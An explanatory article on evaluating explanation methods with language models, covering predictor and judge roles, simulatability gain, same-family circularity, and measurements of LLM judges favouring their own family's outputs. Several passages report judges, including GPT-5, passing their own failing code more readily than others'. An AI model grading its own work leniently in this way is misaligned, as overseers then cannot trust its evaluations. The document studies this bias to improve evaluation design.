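# Grading explanation methods with language models: same-family circularity and cross-family panels

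## The models involved in testing an explanation method

An explanation method is a procedure that produces an account of why a model behaves as it does. Lenders, schools and employers make decisions using predictive models that are too complicated to understand by inspection, and the people affected by the decisions want reasons. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) points out that under the European Union's AI Act, a person subject to a decision based on a high-risk system can demand a clear explanation of the system's part in it. Researchers also want such accounts of language models, mostly to audit them.

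One form of explanation, feature attribution, gives each input a number for its influence on a particular output. SHAP, the most widely used attribution method for tabular data, calculates this number by averaging the input's contribution over all possible combinations of inputs. For a refused loan, it produces a list of signed values, such as +0.135, with one for each item in the application. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) observes that neither the loan officer nor the applicant reads that list.

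A written rationale is a justification in ordinary prose, usually written by the model that made the decision. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which a car kills four men if it drives on and four women if it swerves. The model chose to drive on, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it followed a principle of not taking active measures.

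Other methods look inside the model. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, and a tool called a sparse autoencoder splits these into components, or features, each of which becomes active on particular kinds of text. A description of an internal feature says what kind of text activates it. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that assigns people to occupations, and lists the terms "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth, board-certified" for one of its components. A one-line description of that component might be "dental qualifications".

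### One loan decision, from refusal to score

Van den Bulck and colleagues trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to predict bad credit risk from German loan applications from the 1970s. For one applicant, the forest predicted a 70% risk, above the 25% threshold for refusal. The random forest here is the *explained model*, the model whose behaviour the explanation is about.

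The researchers computed SHAP values for the refusal and gave the three largest to Claude Sonnet 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, along with the applicant's details and the averages among accepted applicants. Claude was the *explainer*, the model that writes the explanation, and it wrote a short narrative addressed to the applicant. It gave the 48-month term as the main reason, compared with an average of around 18 months for approved loans, and the low checking account balance as the second. It added that the credit history had counted slightly in the applicant's favour.

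The same model can be both the explainer and the model being explained. In *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025) asked each of three language models directly for the probability that a borrower would repay and for a brief explanation of its own estimate.

A *reader* is a language model that uses an explanation to perform a task. In the German case, Van den Bulck and colleagues had a Grok model from xAI extract the features mentioned in each narrative, their order, and whether each was described as counting for or against the applicant. They compared these claims with the SHAP values, and the narrative about the 48-month loan matched them on every point.

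That check is possible because there are SHAP values to compare with. In most tests, the reader has a different task. Suppose a language model receives the applicant's file, the refusal and the narrative, and then the file of a second applicant who is identical except that she wants the loan for 18 months. The model must predict whether the random forest would refuse her too. A reader with this task is a *predictor*. If the language model instead receives only the narrative and rates its clarity from one to five, it is a *judge*, a model that rates or compares explanations or work done with them.

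Published papers use these names loosely. Poché and colleagues call the predictor a "simulator". *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) calls it a "judge", although its task is to predict another model's answers. The appendix of *C²R* (2026) uses "Predictor (or Judge)". The task in the prompt is a more reliable guide to what a study measured than the model's label.

### Rating and forecasting

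The judge uses the simpler scoring method. In *XAI-Arena* (2026), for example, a language model gives explanations standardised ratings on several dimensions of quality and from the standpoint of different stakeholders. In aggregate, these ratings correlated closely with human ratings. How they related to technical measures of explanation quality depended on the property.

Ratings are quick to collect and work for any kind of explanation, but they can be made without consulting the explained model. A judge that sees only the loan narrative cannot tell whether the random forest gave any weight to the length of the loan. Singh, Inala and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Interpretability in the Era of Large Language Models*, make a similar complaint about ratings by people, since an explanation that people approve of may not help them in practice.

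Forecasting brings the explained model back in. In the test that Mayne and colleagues ran, the explained model answers a question, for instance whether a described patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. The predictor sees the question, the answer and a second question that differs from the first in one or two details, such as the patient's age. It forecasts the explained model's answer to the second question, once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers put the second question to the explained model too, and count how often each set of forecasts was correct. The difference is the *simulatability gain*:

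simulatability gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

The predictors were right about GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, 69.5% of the time without its explanations and 79.5% with them, a gain of 10 percentage points. For the much larger Claude Opus 4.5, accuracy rose from 74.0% to 81.4%, a gain of 7.4 points. Opus had the higher accuracy with explanations, but it was also easier to predict without them, and its explanations added less. Subtracting the accuracy without explanations removes what a predictor can work out from the questions and the first answer alone.

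A gain can also be negative if explanations mislead the predictor, as the rationale about not taking active measures did. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the sexes, so that driving on would kill four women, GPT-5.2 swerved into the men. Every predictor that had read the rationale failed to predict this. A judge might well have rated the rationale highly, since it is short, clear and principled.

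Descriptions of internal features are tested in much the same way. The explainer receives passages on which the feature is active and writes a description. The predictor receives that description and some new passages, and predicts which ones will activate the feature. Its predictions are then checked against the feature's recorded activity.

### Why language models took over from people

Simulatability tests were first run on people, who saw a model's explanations and tried to predict its outputs. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) still uses human participants alongside language models. Singh and colleagues consider human studies the most realistic form of evaluation. But such studies are expensive and hard to scale, which is the reason Poché and colleagues give for the move to language models.

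In the study by Mayne and colleagues, three of the predictor models each made predictions for about 122,000 cases twice, once with the explanation and once without. At half a minute per prediction, one person would need about 2,000 hours, or a year of full-time work, to match one of these models.

The case is stronger still for internal features, because a single model can have a great many of them. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports a cost of about $50 to write and score descriptions of 540 features, including $45 for scoring. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) reports that explaining 1,000 features with a cheap model costs about $6, even with four rounds of revision for each description.

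At such prices, it is easiest to send every job to the same model. *DLM-Scope* (2026) reports doing this. Its "judge model", OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, writes a description of each feature and then uses that description to predict where the feature will be active.

### When one family writes, reads and grades

A *model family* is a group of models from one developer that share a line of training, such as the Qwen models or the Claude models. Different sizes and versions count as one family. According to *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025), members of a family typically have the same basic architecture and learned from largely overlapping data, so their preferences and biases tend to be correlated. Models from different developers can also be related if one learned from the other's output. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) compared GPT-4o with GPT-4o-mini as explainer and evaluator, which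 tests whether model size matters but not whether the results depend on using OpenAI's models.

Suppose one Claude model writes the loan narrative, a second forecasts from it, and a third grades it. A high score may mean that the narrative explains the random forest well, but it may also come from something the three models have in common. The circularity problem is that the score alone is not enough to distinguish these explanations.

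Shared style is the most obvious candidate. Li and colleagues describe judges that favour a related model's output for its format and wording, and later experiments have found judges favouring their own family in other settings. A narrative could therefore score higher because it sounds like something the judge would have written.

Shared knowledge is harder to see. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about lending, so they can produce sensible reasons for refusing a loan without any information about the credit model that made the decision. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026) reports a test in which language models ranked the factors behind a credit model's predictions without seeing the attributions. Their rankings agreed only partly with those from the credit model itself. The paper suggests that language models without attributions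 fall back on general ideas about credit. A judge with the same ideas will find the resulting explanations convincing. Simulatability gain offers some protection, because a predictor can use its background knowledge both with and without the explanation, and subtracting one score from the other cancels much of the effect. The subtraction would not cancel the advantage of a predictor that understands the explainer's phrasing better than other models do because it comes from the same family.

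Models from the same family may also share mistakes. In data on employees in Saudi Arabia, Van den Bulck and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini correctly stated whether the most important feature had counted for or against the person in 67% of narratives about employees over 30, but in only 34% of those about younger employees. They attribute the errors to a preconception about work experience. A judge with the same preconception would have missed them. But GPT-4.1, also from OpenAI, showed no significant gap in faithfulness between groups in any of the four datasets, so models from the same family do not share every mistake. A shared family is therefore a reason to check a score, but it is little help in estimating how far off the score is.

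Studies differ considerably in which models they use for each role. Of the studies in the table, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) separates explainer and predictor most simply. A Qwen model and a Mistral model each write descriptions, and each is tested on the other's descriptions.

| Study | What the explanation is about | Explainer | Reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van den Bulck and colleagues | Random forests | Five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral AI | Grok 4.20 (xAI), which extracts claims |
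| *DLM-Scope* | Features of the language model Dream-7B | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini, as predictor |
| *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* | Internal features | Qwen2.5-32B and Mistral-Small-24B | The other of the two, as predictor |
| Hong and Roth, rationales | Small Llama, Qwen and Mistral models | The explained model | GPT-5-mini, as predictor |
| Mayne and colleagues, main test | 18 models from five families | The explained model | Five predictors from OpenAI, Google and the Qwen line |

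A cross-family panel extends the exchange between Qwen and Mistral to more models. Models from several families serve as predictor or judge, and the researcher compares the scores they produce. This shows whether a method still scores well, and still outscores competing methods, when the models that read and grade its explanations come from outside the explainer's family.

In one condition of Hong and Roth's study, GPT-4o-mini rewrote feature attributions as fluent sentences, and GPT-5-mini, from the same developer, used them to forecast the answers of a Llama model. The gain was 1.7 points, compared with 0.6 when DeepSeek-R1 was the predictor. This difference is not clear evidence of a family effect, because the gain from the Llama model's own step-by-step reasoning also fell, from 24.0 points to 17.9, and the Llama model is related to neither predictor. Step-by-step reasoning came far ahead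 of the rewritten attributions with both predictors.

Agreement across model families does not guarantee that an explanation is accurate, as the loan study by AlMarri and colleagues illustrates. Its three models, from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, all produced statements that a higher debt-to-income ratio makes repayment less likely. But at high ratios, the SHAP values for Gemma's predictions showed the opposite effect. A panel drawn from these families could still have approved Gemma's statement unanimously, because each model would have produced the same statement about borrowers in general.

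## Deciding which overlaps between roles matter

Whether an overlap between roles is a flaw depends on the claim the researcher hopes to make, so an audit of a planned test starts with that claim. Claude models are the right ones to test if the claim is "These narratives help Claude models predict the random forest." But an all-Claude panel cannot support the general claim "These narratives help readers predict the random forest," so the same overlap is a flaw in that test.

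The researcher then writes down which model fills each role, with its exact version. The list should include any model that revised or filtered the explanations before the test. *DLM-Scope* uses GPT-4o-mini as both explainer and predictor, so its scores measure how well GPT-4o-mini can locate a feature from its own description. That is enough if no other model will use the descriptions.

The table covers six overlaps. Two roles overlap when the same model, or two models from one family, fill them. An optimiser is any procedure that changes explanations to raise a score, such as a loop in which a model rewrites a narrative until a judge approves it.

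| Roles that overlap | False conclusion | When the overlap is legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and explained model | This model's explanations are better than other models' (the judge merely finds its relative's decisions sensible) | The study compares methods on the same explained model, and the judge is equally lenient to each method |
| Judge and explainer | One method explains better than another (the judge merely prefers its own family's prose) | One model writes up every method in a similar style, or the claim concerns only readers from that family |
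| Judge and reader | The explanation helped the reader (the judge merely likes how the reader writes) | The reader answers with a bare yes or no, which leaves no style to prefer |
| Explainer and explained model | The explanation reports how the model decided (the model merely produced a plausible reason) | Self-explanation is the method under test |
| Explainer and predictor | The text would inform any reader (the predictor merely fills its gaps with associations that the family shares) | Only models from that family will use the explanations |
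| Judge and the optimiser's target | Revision made the explanations better (it merely fitted them to the judge) | The judge guides the revision, and a different standard supplies the final score |

Overlap between judge and reader matters when the judge grades the reader's work. Suppose a Claude model reads the loan narrative and writes the applicant advice on reapplying, and another Claude model grades the advice. A high grade may reflect Claude's writing style rather than the quality of the advice. Comparing grades for advice the same reader writes with and without the narrative removes most of this problem, because the style is much the same both times.

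An overlap between explainer and predictor can hide how vague a description is. Suppose an explainer describes a component that responds to dental qualifications as "health credentials". A predictor from the same family might associate that phrase with the same examples and pick out only the dentists, while other predictors would also pick out nurses. The description would score well but mislead most readers.

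One model can also fill more than two roles. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of research on making web content more visible in AI search tools, describes the risk as greatest when the same model rewrites the content, generates the response and scores the result.

How closely the models are related matters too. Li and colleagues measured how much judges favoured models trained on text from a related generator. The preference score averaged 23.6% when the judge and the generator were the same model, 8.9% when they belonged to the same series, and 2.8% when they came from different series in one family. If the budget allows for replacing only one judge, it should be the one that also wrote the explanations.

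### What cancels when two methods are compared

Some overlaps do no harm in a comparison, and a little algebra shows which. The score that judge j gives to method m on explained model e can be written as a sum:

score(m, e, j) = μ + M(m) + E(e) + J(j) + ME(m, e) + MJ(m, j) + EJ(e, j) + MEJ(m, e, j) + noise

Here μ is the overall average. The next three terms are main effects: M(m) is the general quality of the method as the judges see it, E(e) is how well explanations of model e score in general, and J(j) is the judge's leniency or severity. The remaining terms are interactions, meaning effects that depend on a combination:

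- ME(m, e) is how well the method suits that explained model.
- MJ(m, j) is the judge's particular liking for that method.
- EJ(e, j) is the judge's leniency to every explanation of that model.
- MEJ(m, e, j) is a liking that appears only for that method on that model.

*Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) breaks down benchmark scores in the same way, with AI systems in place of methods and test items in place of explained models.

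Now let the same judge score another method, n, on the same explained model, and subtract:

score(m, e, j) − score(n, e, j) = [M(m) − M(n)] + [ME(m, e) − ME(n, e)] + [MJ(m, j) − MJ(n, j)] + [MEJ(m, e, j) − MEJ(n, e, j)] + noise

The terms μ, E, J and EJ cancel because they do not depend on the method. This removes the judge's general severity and any leniency toward one explained model that is the same for every method. Preferences that depend on the method remain.

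Suppose a Claude model makes loan decisions, and a Claude judge scores two explanations of a refusal out of five: a narrative written by Claude and a table of SHAP values. Both deserve 3.0, but the judge adds 0.5 to every score, 0.3 to any explanation of a Claude model, and 0.4 to prose written by Claude. The narrative gets 4.2 and the table gets 3.8. The 0.5 and 0.3 cancel in the comparison because both explanations receive them, so the narrative's 0.4 lead comes entirely from the judge's preference for Claude's prose. If Claude had also turned the SHAP values into prose, that preference would have raised both scores and mostly cancelled.

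Self-explanations complicate this because each model writes its own explanations, so Claude's prose appears only when a Claude model is being explained. A Claude judge's preference for that prose then shows up in MEJ, where it looks as if self-explanation works especially well on Claude models.

Real scores show the same pattern. In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) had five models answer the 80 questions in the MT-Bench benchmark and score one another's answers from 1 to 10. The table gives their average scores for the answers of Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2.

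| Judge | Gemini's answers | GPT's answers | Gemini minus GPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.02 | 7.91 | +0.11 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.98 | 8.81 | +0.17 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.88 | 9.71 | +0.17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.68 | 8.49 | +0.19 |
| GPT-5.2 | 8.20 | 8.67 | −0.47 |

Gemini scored GPT's answers 1.8 points higher than Qwen did, but the two judges nearly agree on the difference between the candidates, because subtracting one candidate's score from the other's cancels out each judge's severity. GPT-5.2 ranks the candidates in the opposite order, and its difference is about 0.6 points away from the average of the other four judges. The subtraction shows where the judges disagree, but not who is right, since GPT-5.2 might have noticed a merit that the others missed. Gemini doesn't show the same shift toward its own answers, as its lead is no larger when Gemini is the judge than when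 Llama is.

A judge's severity cancels out only if the same judge scores both methods. If different judges score them, a lenient judge can push the weaker method ahead. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes this danger for model rankings. Side-by-side comparison removes severity by design. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), every comparison split one unit of support between two candidates, so no judge could be generous to both. The panel still showed a family preference of 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points.

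A judge's severity must also be roughly constant, but often isn't. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared language models' marks with human marks for essays from ENEM, a Brazilian exam scored from 0 to 1,000. On average, the models marked the weakest fifth of essays 62 points above the human marks and the strongest fifth 216 points below them. A judge that compresses the scale like this shrinks the gap between a good method and a bad one, and subtraction does not restore it.

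A judge that compresses its scores into a narrow range can also appear to favour its own answers. In the data from Zhu and colleagues, Qwen ranked its own answers joint first, although the panel as a whole ranked them last. They consider this consistent with self-preference, but Qwen's average scores for all five models lay between 7.87 and 8.02, and a judge that can barely tell answers apart would produce much the same result.

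An absolute score includes errors that subtraction would remove from a comparison. An average narrative score of 4.2 out of five, for example, still includes the effect of the judge's severity. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026), which varies the rating model and the prompt as well as the patient, applies the general rule that only interactions involving the thing being compared add error to a comparison, while an absolute score also includes error from all the other effects.

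Anand shows that scoring more test cases doesn't reduce the error from a single judge's remaining preference for particular systems. Only adding judges does. Estimating these interactions requires a panel in which every judge scores every method on every explained model.

Sometimes the direction of a possible preference is enough to judge whether an overlap matters, without an estimate of its size. In Hong and Roth's study, the predictor, GPT-5-mini, would have favored the attributions rewritten by GPT-4o-mini if sharing a family gave any advantage, yet these still lost to step-by-step reasoning. The overlap could explain that ranking only if GPT-5-mini did worse with text from its own family. Such reversals are possible, at least among judges. In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) found that Llama 3 8B scored its own answers lower than their quality warranted.

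### When the judge's prompt mirrors the writer's

The explainer's and judge's prompts can overlap, as well as their models. Suppose the explainer's instructions are to name the three most influential features and compare each with the average accepted applicant, and the judge's rubric awards points for exactly these things. Any model that follows the instructions will score well, whether or not the features it names mattered to the random forest. A plain SHAP table will lose points for lacking comparisons, even though only the explainer was told to include them.

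*Prompt-level circularity* occurs when the judge is prompted to look for what the explainer was prompted to produce. *Family-level circularity* comes from what related models share, such as style and background beliefs, and can persist when the prompts have nothing in common. A rubric that mirrors the explainer's prompt is a legitimate test of whether the explainer follows instructions, but it provides little evidence about whether the explanation is true of the explained model.

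Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Insider Knowledge*, came close to isolating the effect of the prompt. They built Crucible, a system that writes reports with citations, and scored it with AutoArgue, an automatic judge that checks whether a report covers a human-written list of key facts, called nuggets, and whether the citations support the sentences. Both systems used Llama-3.3-70B. In one variant, Crucible ran its draft sentences through AutoArgue's own citation prompt and discarded those that failed. Its citation support score rose by 18 to 20%. Since the model stayed the same, a preference for Llama's writing is unlikely to explain the increase.

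Part of that gain may be real. When the researchers read two of the reports, one researcher found the citations in the filtered version more faithful. They call the overall effect of access to the prompts a weak signal. Access to the answers had a much larger effect. When Crucible also received the list of nuggets, it scored 0.97 to 0.99 on the main measures. In a test of explanations, the equivalent would be an explainer with access to the features the judge will check for, or to the changed cases the predictor will be tested on.

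A panel of judges from several families will probably miss prompt-level circularity if they all use one rubric, because every judge rewards the same checklist. Rewriting the rubric leaves family preference in place, so a pilot should check the two problems separately. In the first check, the researcher keeps the judge but gives it a rubric written by someone who has not seen the explainer's prompt. In the second, the researcher keeps the original rubric and changes the judge's family. If both change at once, a drop in the score could come from either change. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DoGMaTiQ*, report that their method of generating nuggets resisted circularity when they combined grounding in source documents with a model from another family. That combination is a sensible defence, but the result does not show how much the change of family contributed.

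The problem is more direct when the judge is also the optimiser's target. *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment* (Clarke and Dietz, 2024) discusses this for search engines, where language models now rate whether a document is relevant to a query. It argues that such a judge does the same job as a model that re-ranks search results, so a search engine that uses the judge's ratings for its final ranking will score well with that judge. According to Dietz and colleagues, one such judge had ranked systems much as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.89 (1 means identical order). The correlation fell to 0.63 once systems contained judge components, and to 0.38 among the top ten.

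Optimising with a judge's feedback can be worthwhile. Dietz, in *LLM-Judge-as-a-System*, points out that re-ranking with a language model improved search results according to human assessors. Similarly, a judge's comments may turn a poor loan narrative into a good one. But that judge's score then reflects the revision process, so evidence of improvement has to come from elsewhere.

### The dispute over using the same model

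Practitioners disagree about how much these overlaps should worry them. Hamel Husain, a machine-learning engineer, writes in *Can I use the same model for both the main task and evaluation?* (hamel.dev, 2025) that using one model for both is "usually fine", because judging is a different task from the one being judged. His advice applies to judges that answer a narrow yes/no question. The team checks the judge against human labels not used to develop it, measuring the true positive rate (the share of good outputs the judge passes) and the true negative rate (the share of bad outputs it fails). Husain accepts that models can be biased towards their own outputs, but he would try another model only if agreement with people stays poor, since adding a provider can take an organisation real effort.

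Laura Dietz, a computer scientist, is far more sceptical in the University of New Hampshire's *Which LLM-as-a-Judge Should I (Not) Adopt*. She argues that a judge working from a single prompt is ineffective because that prompt usually mirrors the one that produced the output. In her view, a better rubric will not help, because the judge shares the blind spots of the model that wrote the output and gives high scores with no sign that anything is wrong. She proposes that human experts decide which pieces of information a good output must contain, and that the language model only check whether each is present.

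Dietz leaves to the model the kind of narrow check that Husain recommends. Both would presumably accept a judge that answers "Does the narrative say that the 48-month term counted against the applicant?" when the right answer is known from the SHAP values. Dietz would reject "Is this a good explanation?" as the whole test, and Husain does not recommend questions of that kind. But Husain wants human labels to check the judge, whereas Dietz also wants people to set the criteria and renew them as systems change.

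The best evidence against relying on narrow questions alone comes from *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026). The study gave 12 judges yes/no questions that a program can answer, such as whether a response avoids commas or whether code passes a test. It then compared how often each judge wrongly passed its own failed outputs and those of unrelated models. On code, eight of the 12 were significantly more forgiving of their own failures. GPT-5 gave the right verdict 97% of the time but was still about 20 times as likely to pass its own failing code as that of unrelated models. A judge that seldom errs can reach such a ratio with few mistakes, but overall accuracy would not have revealed the pattern at all.

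Some evidence still supports Husain's position. On the simpler instruction checks, 11 of the 12 judges favoured their own outputs, but the preference was statistically significant for only two. Pombal and colleagues also found much stronger self-preference when judges chose between two outputs than when they answered yes/no questions.

To support a comparison of explanation methods, his validation step needs to calculate the judge's true positive and true negative rates separately for each method and each writer's model family. Suppose a judge assesses 100 inadequate narratives from its own family and 100 from other families, and wrongly passes 15 of its own family's and 5 of the others'. Its true negative rate over all 200 is 90%, which many teams would accept, but the rate is 85% for its own family and 95% for the others. Suppose also that two methods each produce adequate narratives half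 the time, and the judge passes 95% of the adequate ones. The method written by the judge's family then gets a pass rate of 55%, and the other gets 50%, although they are equally good. *LLJ Cards* (2026), a set of documentation questions for people who use language models as judges, also recommends breaking results down this way where appropriate.

Dietz's position needs qualifying too. "Ineffective" is a strong word for judges that only share a prompt with the writer, because her own experiment with Crucible found a weak signal from the prompts and near-perfect scores only with the answer key. Her case is much stronger for judges that an optimiser has targeted.

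She also doubts that judges from other families solve the problem. In the University of New Hampshire's *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component*, she argues that developers can optimise against any safeguard they can build into a system, including a panel of several families, and that different families still learn from overlapping text. She considers human judgement the one standard that developers cannot build in. Her argument is strongest when developers improve a method against the same panel over many rounds. It is weaker for a single study with a judge the developers never consulted, because the explanations have not yet been fitted to that judge. An audit should therefore record which judges helped develop each method and reserve at least one family for the final test.

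## Measuring how far a judge favours its own family

*Family preference* is the extra score a candidate gets from a judge of its own family, compared with the scores other judges give it. *Self-preference* is the special case in which the judge wrote the output itself. Raw scores alone don't show either preference, because outputs from the judge's family may deserve high scores.

A sound measure of self-preference has to remove the effects of both the candidate text's quality and the judge's leniency. Two early studies are open to objection on these points. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) compared the scores that models gave their own text with the scores they gave other models' text, and related the gap to how well the models recognised their own writing. Spiliopoulou and colleagues object that such a gap can reflect real differences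 in quality. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) compared a judge's scores for its own text with those of an independent judge, but one judge may be more lenient than the other.

### Four families judging one another

Awuni and colleagues designed their study around this requirement. They used four families of models that anyone can download: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Each family answered 194 prompts from three collections of chat questions, which gave six pairs of answers per prompt. A judge from each family compared every pair twice, once in each order, for a total of 194 × 6 × 2 × 4 = 9,312 judgements. No judge scored its own output, so the study measures family preference rather than self-preference.

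An answer scored 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, averaged over the two orders. A judge's support for a candidate family is the average of these scores over all prompts and opponents. The two families' scores in each pair add up to 1, and each family appears in three of the six pairs, so a judge's support for the four families always adds up to 6/3 = 2.00.

| Family | Support from its own judge | Its own judge's average support for the other families | Row contrast | Other judges' average support for this family | Column contrast |
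|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.460 | 0.160 | 0.544 | 0.076 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.486 | 0.056 | 0.509 | 0.034 |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.486 | 0.057 | 0.459 | 0.084 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.501 | −0.004 | 0.421 | 0.076 |

The row contrast measures bias by subtracting a judge's average support for the other families from its support for its own. The Qwen judge gave Qwen 0.620 and the other three families an average of 0.460, a contrast of 0.160. The Yi judge gave Yi 0.497 and the others an average of 0.501, a contrast of −0.004. By this measure, the Qwen judge is badly biased and the Yi judge is impartial.

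But the judges from other families also preferred Qwen's answers to Yi's, scoring them 0.544 and 0.421 respectively, so an impartial judge would have favoured Qwen too. The column contrast allows for this by holding the candidate fixed and changing the judge. Qwen's answers got 0.620 from the Qwen judge and 0.544 from the others, a difference of 0.076. Yi's got 0.497 from the Yi judge and 0.421 from the others, also a difference of 0.076. The Yi judge looked fair in the row contrast because it had raised the scores of Yi's weak answers almost to the level of the rest.

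A little algebra shows what went wrong. The support that judge j gives candidate c is

P(j, c) = 0.5 + b(c) + γ(j, c)

where b(c) is the candidate's general strength and γ(j, c) is the judge's particular liking for that candidate, an interaction of the kind that survives when a researcher subtracts one method's score from another's. Both are deviations from an average, so the b values sum to zero over the candidates, and the γ values sum to zero along every row and column. The judge's severity needs no term because every row has the same total. For family f, the two contrasts come to

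row contrast = 4/3 × [b(f) + γ(f, f)]

column contrast = 4/3 × γ(f, f)

The Qwen and Yi judges favour their own families equally (γ = 0.057), but the families differ in strength, with b at 0.063 for Qwen and −0.060 for Yi. Because the row contrast adds b to γ, it overstates the Qwen judge's preference and is almost zero for Yi.

Across the four families, γ(f, f) ranges only from 0.025 to 0.063, while b ranges from −0.060 to 0.063, so most of the variation in the row contrast comes from candidate strength. Awuni and colleagues estimated each family's ability with the Bradley–Terry model, which infers strength from wins and losses. They found that ability had a correlation of 0.95 with the row contrast and −0.24 with the column contrast. Four points are too few for a correlation to prove much, but the formula predicts that ability and the row contrast will be correlated.

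The b terms cancel when averaged over the families, so both contrasts give 6.7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 8.4. A study that reports only the overall average therefore avoids this error. The error matters when someone uses the row contrast to decide which judge to drop. Here, the study would have kept Yi and dropped Qwen, even though both have the same preference for their own family.

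The 6.7-point figure also depends on the other judges, because each favoured its own candidate, which lowers the other candidates' scores in pairwise comparisons. Compared with the average of all four judges, the same-family judge added about 5 points.

### How firm the estimate is

The column contrast removes the effect of a family's average strength, but a Qwen judge might still be good at recognising merit in particular Qwen answers. To look for quality that the panel had missed, Awuni and colleagues had three language-processing researchers compare 400 pairs of answers without knowing which models had written them. They dropped one researcher, who rarely agreed with the others, before analysing family preference. The remaining two agreed on 266 pairs, of which 248 could be matched to verdicts from all four judges.

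On these pairs, a regression predicted each judge's support from whether it shared the candidate's family. The coefficient was 0.370 in log-odds, so a shared family multiplied the odds of support by about 1.45. Adding the human verdict as a predictor changed the coefficient to 0.382, which means that human judgments of quality did not explain the preference.

This check is weaker than it looks because all four judges compared the same pairs. The same-family and cross-family scores therefore already covered answers of equal quality, which left little to correct using the human verdict. A sharper test would be to count how often people agreed with the same-family judge when no other judge did.

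The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Across 72 variants of the analysis, the estimate was always positive but ranged from 3.9 to 23.1 points. Removing the Qwen judge lowered the estimate to 3.7 points. A repeat with smaller judges at higher numerical precision gave an overall estimate of 6.6 points, though the intervals for Qwen and Llama reached zero. The team had excluded a fifth family, Falcon, under rules it set before computing the preference scores, because the Falcon judge rated 88.5% of comparisons as ties.

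Even a modest preference can change results. When one judge on a panel shared a family with one of the two candidates, 18.5% of outcomes differed from those of a panel with all four families.

### Familiar text

A judge may favour its own family because the text is familiar to it. A language model assigns a probability to each token, or piece of text, given what comes before it. Awuni and colleagues recorded the average log-probability that each judge assigned to the tokens in the first 400 characters of every answer. The average was −0.69 for answers from the judge's own family and −1.38 for other answers. These correspond to typical token probabilities of about 50% and 25%, so text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to it.

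The researchers then added this measure to a regression that already controlled for quality, style and length. The same-family coefficient fell by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116, but remained statistically significant.

The regression does not establish that familiarity causes 61% of family preference. It is nonlinear, so a coefficient can change size merely because another predictor is added. Similar training could make a judge both predict certain text well and rate it highly, even if predictability itself does not raise the rating. Predictable text may also be better, since clear, conventional sentences are easy to predict and read. An experiment to isolate the cause would have to vary how predictable the answers are while keeping their quality the same.

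In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) offer a partial solution. They measured how much more often a judge chose its own answers than a reference panel chose those same answers. They then had a third model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrite both answers in the same style, and measured again. With an "attractive" style, the gap fell from 18.7 to 7.2 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B, and from 3.3 to 1.4 for Llama-3.1-70B. According to their checks, the rewriting changed the meaning of the answers little.

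That is evidence that wording influences the judges, although the rewriting may have changed formatting and tone as well as predictability. Rewriting could also serve as a control in tests of explanations. If a neutral model rewrites every narrative and the ranking of the methods changes, the judges were probably responding to the prose.

### Verdicts that change with the order

When Awuni and colleagues swapped the order of two answers in their four-family study, the judge picked a different winner in 55.4% of cases. The rate was 78.8% for Gemma, 53.4% for Yi, 47.3% for Llama and 42.1% for Qwen.

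Random inconsistency alone cannot raise this rate above 50%. If a judge prefers one answer and picks it with probability p each time, independently, its two verdicts differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 0.5. A judge that chooses by position can exceed that. If it picks whichever answer comes first with probability q, its verdicts differ with probability q² + (1 − q)², which approaches 1 as q approaches 1. Gemma's rate of 78.8% corresponds to a q of about 0.88.

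Counting a reversed pair as 0.5 cancels the effect of position, but it also discards any family preference on that pair. Gemma's score for its own family was 0.543 even though nearly four-fifths of its pairs counted as 0.5. If Gemma reversed its verdict as often on pairs that included a Gemma answer as on other pairs, and the few ties are ignored, it must have chosen the Gemma answer in about 70% of the pairs where it did not reverse its verdict.

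The estimate for the whole panel rises from 6.7 to 21.1 points when only stable pairs count. Awuni and colleagues do not present 21.1 as the true value. Qwen has many more stable pairs than Gemma, so dropping the unstable ones changes the mix of judges as well as the mix of answers.

A researcher who showed each pair only once could mistake position bias for favouritism. An all-Gemma panel disagreed with the balanced panel on 58.3% of comparisons, and position bias probably accounts for much of that. Rating explanations one at a time avoids the problem, but the score then depends again on how severe the judge is.

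### Other standards of comparison

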